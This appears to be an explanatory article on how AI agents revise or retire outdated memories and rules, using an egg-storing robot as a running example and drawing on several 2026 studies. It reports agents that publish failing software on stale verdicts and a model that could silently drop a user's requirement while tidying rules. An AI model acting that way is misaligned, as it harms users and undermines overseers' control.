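The system starts from A and traces what depends on it. D depended on A, F on D, and G on F, so the system stops using all three, including the rule about butter. B, C and E did not depend on A, so the robot keeps them. If the family later gives up its hens, A becomes true again and the system restores D, F and G without any new reasoning.

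Suppose a doctor has also told someone in the family to keep all eggs cold (H). D now has two independent reasons, so D, F and G still hold without A. A system that deleted everything derived from A would have removed a rule that was still right.

*PACMI* (2026), which applies truth maintenance to agents' memories, contrasts Doyle's approach with one that Johan de Kleer published in 1986. Doyle's system marks each conclusion as currently supported or unsupported. De Kleer's system stores each conclusion with every set of assumptions that would support it. For F, those sets are {A, B, C, E} and {H, E}. If A fails, {H, E} still supports F, but if H fails too, F has no support. De Kleer's system can also work out the consequences of several sets of assumptions at once.

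A conclusion can still be true after it loses its support. The robot no longer has a reason for the rule, but the family might still prefer cold eggs, so the robot should ask.

### Why a model's answer seldom comes with usable reasons

Truth maintenance needs a complete record of reasons, and a language model does not produce one. Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, tested whether such a record could be reconstructed or requested. Claude Sonnet read 300 cancer research abstracts, 61 of them from papers since retracted, and built a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things. The graph also contained merges (decisions that two names refer to the same thing) and short summaries of related facts.

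One way to find out what depended on the retracted papers is to rebuild the graph without them and compare the two versions. Removing those papers changed 6,248 items. But two graphs built from the same 300 abstracts differed in 29,475 items, because the model samples its output, so the comparison could not separate the effect of the retractions from random variation.

Choudhary's system, PolyGraph, instead has the model write a "receipt" for each item in the same call that creates the item. Like de Kleer's sets, a receipt lists alternative bundles of evidence, each supposed to be enough to support the item by itself. When a source fails, ordinary software checks in milliseconds whether any bundle is still intact.

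To find out whether the receipts were accurate, Choudhary removed the failed evidence and asked the model five times whether it would still reach the same conclusion. One test removed the retracted papers, and the other removed every fact that used a particular type of relation. The receipts for merges agreed with this check in 68% and 85% of cases. Those for summaries agreed in only 33% and 36%, and nearly all the mistakes involved keeping a summary that the model would no longer have written.

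The summaries did badly because each had several sentences but only one receipt, so evidence for one sentence could keep the whole summary in use after the other sentences had lost their support. When the model wrote a receipt for each sentence, agreement rose to 100% and 88%. An agent that may need to withdraw rules later should therefore ask for the reasons behind each claim separately, not for one list at the end of a long answer.

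The usual method, deleting only the facts taken directly from retracted papers, reduced the share of searches that returned an item that had lost its support from 32.2% to 28.0%. Trusting the receipts for merges but not for summaries cut it to 0.4%. However, the check measures only whether the model would repeat a conclusion, which it might do because it learned the claim in training, even if the remaining papers don't support it. Each comparison also covered only 7 to 29 merges or summaries.

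### Storing dependencies when they are in view

Agents that check software before publishing it face the same problem. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that remembers that a code library passed its check. The library passed because a machine-learning model it uses had passed, and that model had passed because its signing key was valid. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked. The message doesn't mention the library, so the old verdict stays in memory, and the agent publishes the library without checking it again.

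The Tether system records what each verdict depends on when the agent reaches it, since the connection is usually in the conversation at that point. Before showing the agent a stored "pass" verdict, software follows these dependencies through the whole memory. If any of them has failed, the software marks the verdict as unsettled, and the agent can check it again.

The table shows how often agents published software that had failed because of a dependency. All the agents used GPT-6 Luna and had instructions to reuse what was already established in their memory.

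| Memory | Failing software published | Checks per item |
|---|---|---|
| None, check everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Separate facts, without dependencies | 62% | 0.27 |
| Mem0 | 42% | 0.50 |
| Separate facts, ignoring all earlier passes after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Ignoring every earlier pass was as safe as Tether but needed 32% more checks. It needs no record of dependencies, so it is a sensible fallback when failures are rare. In a working agent, where failures keep occurring, it would check almost everything.

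A larger prompt did not make up for the missing links. The agent with separate facts still published 25% of the failing software even when it could see its whole memory while writing and reading.

Tether did much worse when users stated a dependency in a different session from the verdict, publishing 9.4% of the failing software if the dependency came first and 22.1% if it came later. The agent published 1 of 370 failing items when Tether had recorded every link, but 40 of 81 when a link was missing. A weaker model that missed more links and more reports of failure published 30%. Wang and colleagues conclude that an agent with incomplete links should still check everything if even one bad release is unacceptable.

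Other systems have a model look for dependencies after the fact. In TRACE, one step proposes pairs of old and new statements that might conflict, and another checks each pair against the original records. For example, a later conversation about trains does not cancel a travel plan, but a change of destination may. Xiong and colleagues do not guarantee that this finds every dependency. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) warns that wrong judgements about dependencies can lead a system to make needless revisions or miss necessary ones. *PACMI* avoids this problem in its benchmark because people supplied the dependencies.

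An agent may also need to reconsider decisions it has made but not yet carried out. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (2026) recommends recording what each decision depends on and checking relevant news against it until it is too late to change the decision. For example, the robot might have planned on Monday to clear the shelf on Friday. If the egg rule is corrected on Wednesday, the robot also needs to apply the correction to that plan.

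### Expiry dates and version tags

When a rule's expiry date passes, the agent asks the model again, whether or not anything has changed. This requires no record of the reasons for the rule, but choosing the date is difficult. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) sorted questions into five classes and estimated how quickly the web pages that answer them change. The half-life is the time after which half the pages would have changed. The last column shows when the chance of a change reaches 10%, which is after about 0.152 half-lives if changes arrive at a steady rate.

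| Type of question | Estimated half-life | Expiry for a 10% chance of change |
|---|---|---|
| Timeless | 22 days | 3.3 days |
| Slow | 16 days | 2.4 days |
| Medium | 15 hours | 2.3 hours |
| Fast | 3 hours | 27 minutes |
| Real-time | 30 seconds | 5 seconds |

These times are probably too short for most stored answers, because a page can change while the answer on it stays the same. A supposedly timeless answer should not need replacing after three days. The researchers revisited the pages after about 1 hour, 12 hours, 24 hours and 7 days, so the longest and shortest half-lives are also outside the range they observed.

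No half-life would suit the egg rule well, because the rule could stay right for ten years and then become wrong in an afternoon. If it expired every month, the robot would ask 120 needless questions over those ten years and could still be wrong for up to a month after the hens arrived.

A version tag ties an item to what it depends on rather than to a date. *AGENT GYM*, a framework from Google Cloud for correcting agents that process business documents, has a model extract checks from a company's rule book. The software stores the checks with a hash, a short code computed from the book's text. If the text changes, the hash changes too, and the model extracts the checks again. This works because everything the checks depend on is in one file.

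Tether also checks again whenever there is a new version of anything in the chain. This withdrew 9.6% of the passes that were still valid. But it helped in a test with 24 real security warnings about code in the Go programming language. When users mentioned a warning only in passing, the agent often failed to record which versions it affected. The version check still caught all the software that depended on those versions, because a newer version was on record. Without this check, the agent would have published 54% of that software.

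### Retiring an item when a newer one contradicts it

An agent can also wait until new information contradicts a rule, but it then has to recognise the contradiction. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) found that text similarity is nearly useless for recognising contradictions. "The service runs on port 8080" differs from "the service runs on port 8000" by one number, while a harmless rewording may change half the sentence. On 98 labelled pairs, contradictions were slightly more similar to the original statement (0.812) than duplicates were (0.800).

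Yadav's system, MemStrata, splits a statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as the service, its port and 8080. If a new statement has the same subject and relation as a stored one but a different value, ordinary software gives the old statement an end date and links it to its replacement. Searches return only current statements, but the old ones stay on record.

On four tests with changing software facts, MemStrata answered 95–100% of questions correctly, compared with 20–43% for ordinary similarity search. When the agent had to answer, it gave the old value 15–40% of the time with ordinary search and 0–3% of the time with MemStrata. The tests had only 20 to 30 cases each, built from templates with a single changing value, and Yadav works for the company behind MemStrata. Everyday conversation is harder to split up into separate values. For example, someone who mentions collecting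 eggs from the hen house has not stated a new value for where the family buys them.

Another reason to let software choose the current fact is that agents do it badly themselves. *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness* (2026) discusses a test in which every fact has a number and the instructions explain that higher numbers are newer. The best published system it lists scored 54% on simple questions, while Mem0 scored 18% and Graphiti 7%. None of the 22 systems scored above 7% on questions that combined several facts. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that finding the new fact is not enough, so the old one also has to be removed from the prompt.

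Later results, instead of a new statement, may contradict a rule about how to act. *TEPA* gives each memory a key that describes the kind of task. It also counts the later results that support or contradict the memory. With s supporting results and f contradicting ones, it estimates the memory's reliability as (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), and revokes the memory if this falls below 0.3 after at least five results. This test alone would be slow, because a memory with 20 successes would need 49 failures to be revoked. So TEPA also revokes a memory if its recent success rate is below 34% and it has at least three results.

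In a simulation where the right tool for a task suddenly changed, agents succeeded 95.0% of the time with TEPA, 30.9% with no memory and 21.0% when they kept every memory active. Overwriting old entries did no better than keeping everything, because an agent following an old memory rarely achieved the success needed to replace it. The pattern held when the agents worked with real files.

The other results were less impressive. On changing user preferences, a version of TEPA that tests new memories before using them scored 91.0%, about the same as having no memory. It tied with simple overwriting at 89.0% on facts stated directly, and scored 4.0% on questions that combined several facts. The researchers also gave TEPA clean keys in these experiments, and its results declined as they added errors to the keys.

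*MoM* (2026) explains why marking entries as superseded works better in databases than in agents' memories. A database has fixed fields to match on, its software writes to it correctly, and there is time to search all of it. An agent has to infer what each entry is about from ordinary language, relies on a model that makes mistakes, and can read only part of its memory at once.

### Storing a correction with its limits

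When a person corrects an agent, the agent has to decide how widely the correction applies. If someone tells the egg robot to leave the eggs out, the instruction might apply to these two eggs, to this house or to every house. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns corrections to coding agents into rules that specify the behaviour, where it applies, its conditions and its exceptions. Each rule has to be based on the user's own words. The system does not store instructions meant for a single task, and it keeps a correction inactive if its meaning or scope is unclear.

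Later feedback can revise or replace a rule, but TellOnce removes an existing requirement only if the user explicitly retracts it. This prevents a model from dropping a requirement unnoticed while tidying up the rules. It also means that the robot would keep the counter rule for eggs after the last hen died, unless the user retracted it.

TellOnce also tries to turn each rule into a check on the agent's work. A model writes examples that follow the rule, break it or fall outside it. A separate model call labels the examples without seeing the intended labels. TellOnce uses the check only if the two sets of labels match and the check gives the right result on every example. If three rounds of revision fail, the rule remains as advice or stays inactive.

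In a preliminary test with real corrections from one user, six models followed 31.6% of the relevant preferences without any rules, 55.0% with all the rules in the prompt, and 70.1% with scoped rules and checks. The main tests used simulated users, who corrected agents during training tasks and then stayed silent. On ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna broke a learned preference in 34.7% of rounds with TellOnce and 73.6% with the best competing system. Claude Haiku 4.5 still broke one in 68.8%, down from 88.1%. The stored rules did not change during the final tests, and Zhou, Guo and colleagues tested revision mainly on separate components. The results therefore support TellOnce's method of storing corrections more strongly than its method of removing them.

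*AGENT GYM* (Ghiasnezhad Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) leaves corrections to experts in the business. The expert describes a mistake in ordinary language, such as an error in handling an invoice, and a model proposes a rule to correct such output. Ordinary software then checks that the rule's conditions match the original case and tests them on a sample of earlier cases. If the rule catches cases it shouldn't, the model adds conditions and tries again, up to three times. The expert sees any remaining problems and makes the final decision.

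This check catches common side effects better than rare ones. If a rule wrongly affects 2% of cases, a random sample of 50 will contain none of them about 36% of the time.

Each rule has a switch that takes it out of use without deleting it, and the framework backs up all the rules before every change, so an expert can undo a mistake. But the framework does not yet track how well each rule performs, schedule reviews or retire rules that nobody needs, so someone has to notice a bad rule before it can be fixed. The framework has been built for only one task, processing invoices.

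### Choosing which rules to re-check

An agent with thousands of stored items can re-check only a few before it acts. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tests which ones models choose. In the main scenario, an agent is advising a company with falling results. It inherits six one-line memories and may look up the source of two. One memory is a warning not to repeat a targeted discount because it made customers leave. A later record withdraws the warning, but the agent sees that record only if it looks up that memory.

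The agents looked up the warning only about 20% of the time, compared with about 70% when the researcher removed the prohibition from the same memory. Agents therefore seem to check a rule less when it reads as settled. After the warning had gone out of date, about three quarters of the agents' decisions still followed it.

Nakayashiki then kept the limit at two but always used one of the checks on the warning. The share of decisions that fitted the current record rose by 74 percentage points in the first run, 73 in a repeat with new wording and 61 in a scenario about choosing a supplier. That scenario contained contradictory deadlines, and correcting them raised the gain to 73 points. In a later test with ten more models, the gain was 62 points.

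The researcher knew which memory was out of date, so these gains show what better choices could achieve rather than how a working agent would perform. The table shows how often agents found the outdated memory themselves as the number of checks increased.

| Checks allowed, out of six | Agents that looked up the stale warning | Expected if they chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 17% |
| 2 | 17% | 33% |
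| 3 | 42% | 50% |
| 4 | 89% | 67% |

With one or two checks, the agents did worse than chance. Showing them the date of the latest source for each memory did not clearly help. Three of the sources had changed, and the agents could not tell from the dates which change mattered.

A one-sentence instruction to check first the memories that limit or forbid an action under consideration helped far more. With two checks, decisions that fitted the current record rose from 16 of 150 to all 150. An instruction to check the oldest memories made no difference. The test favored the first instruction, though, because only three of the six memories stated a limit and the stale one happened to forbid the most tempting action. With a single check, that instruction led agents to the right memory 44% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from picking one of the three at random. In a memory with hundreds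 of prohibitions, most of the checks would probably go to valid ones.

A fuller priority would also account for how often the robot uses a rule and how much harm each mistake does. Suppose a rule about eggs has a 10% chance of being stale, the robot uses it 20 times a month, and each mistake is as bad as 5 wasted steps. Leaving the rule unchecked for a month then does as much harm, on average, as 0.1 × 20 × 5 = 10 wasted steps. For a rule about medicine with a 2% chance of being stale, two uses a month and mistakes as bad as 1,000 wasted steps, the figure is 0.02 × 2 × 1,000 = 40. The robot should check the medicine rule first, even though it is less likely to be wrong.

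### Deleting or archiving

Archiving a bad rule is usually better than deleting it. The agent can restore an archived rule if conditions change back, and people can use the record to find out why the agent acted as it did. The record can also stop the agent from learning the same mistake again. If the egg robot keeps a note that the fridge rule failed in this house, it can include the note when it next queries its language model about eggs, or ask the family instead. If the rule were simply deleted, the robot would have no evidence against the model's answer.

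But an archive helps only if the agent does not treat its contents as current. CUPMEM prevents that mistake, but Graphiti's standard search did not. Tether leaves the stored records unchanged and recalculates which verdicts to withdraw each time the agent reads its memory. When Wang and colleagues saved the withdrawals in the memory instead, the agent published more failing software (2.0%, up from 0.3%) because the model that updated the memory later misread them.

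Privacy is the main reason to delete a fact rather than mark it as inactive, for example when a guest asks the robot to forget an allergy. According to *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026), deletion has to cover the source, everything derived from it and any cached copies within the scope of the request. To find all of these, an agent needs the same record of dependencies that it needs for corrections. That record can't be used to remove a fact from the weights of a student model that has already learned it.

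### When to involve a person

Whether an agent should correct its rules without asking depends mainly on what happens when it is wrong. If it wrongly withdraws the fridge rule, it has to reason about eggs again, which takes a few model calls. Software can safely make this kind of correction automatically, as likelihood-ratio retirement does. Deletion by history is riskier to automate because its mistakes are permanent. With a lenient model as judge, it also removed good records.

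Writing a replacement needs more care, because the new rule can also be wrong. Tests can screen some replacements automatically. The cautious version of TEPA runs three trials by default: one where the new memory should help, one where it might do harm, and one on an unrelated task. At least 60% of the trials must go well, including the one where the memory should help. Three trials are very little evidence for a rule the agent may use hundreds of times, so it makes sense to keep the old rule and watch the new one closely.

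Rules that forbid something need different treatment from rules that permit it, because withdrawing a prohibition lets an agent do something it could not do before, whereas withdrawing a permission makes it more careful. A robot that stops trusting its rule about nut allergies should not conclude that it may serve nuts. When an agent doubts a prohibition, it can hold off on the action and ask a person, even if the evidence against the rule looks strong. *AGENT GYM* makes a similar distinction by letting one expert approve a correction to individual cases but requiring several people to approve changes to the basic rules.
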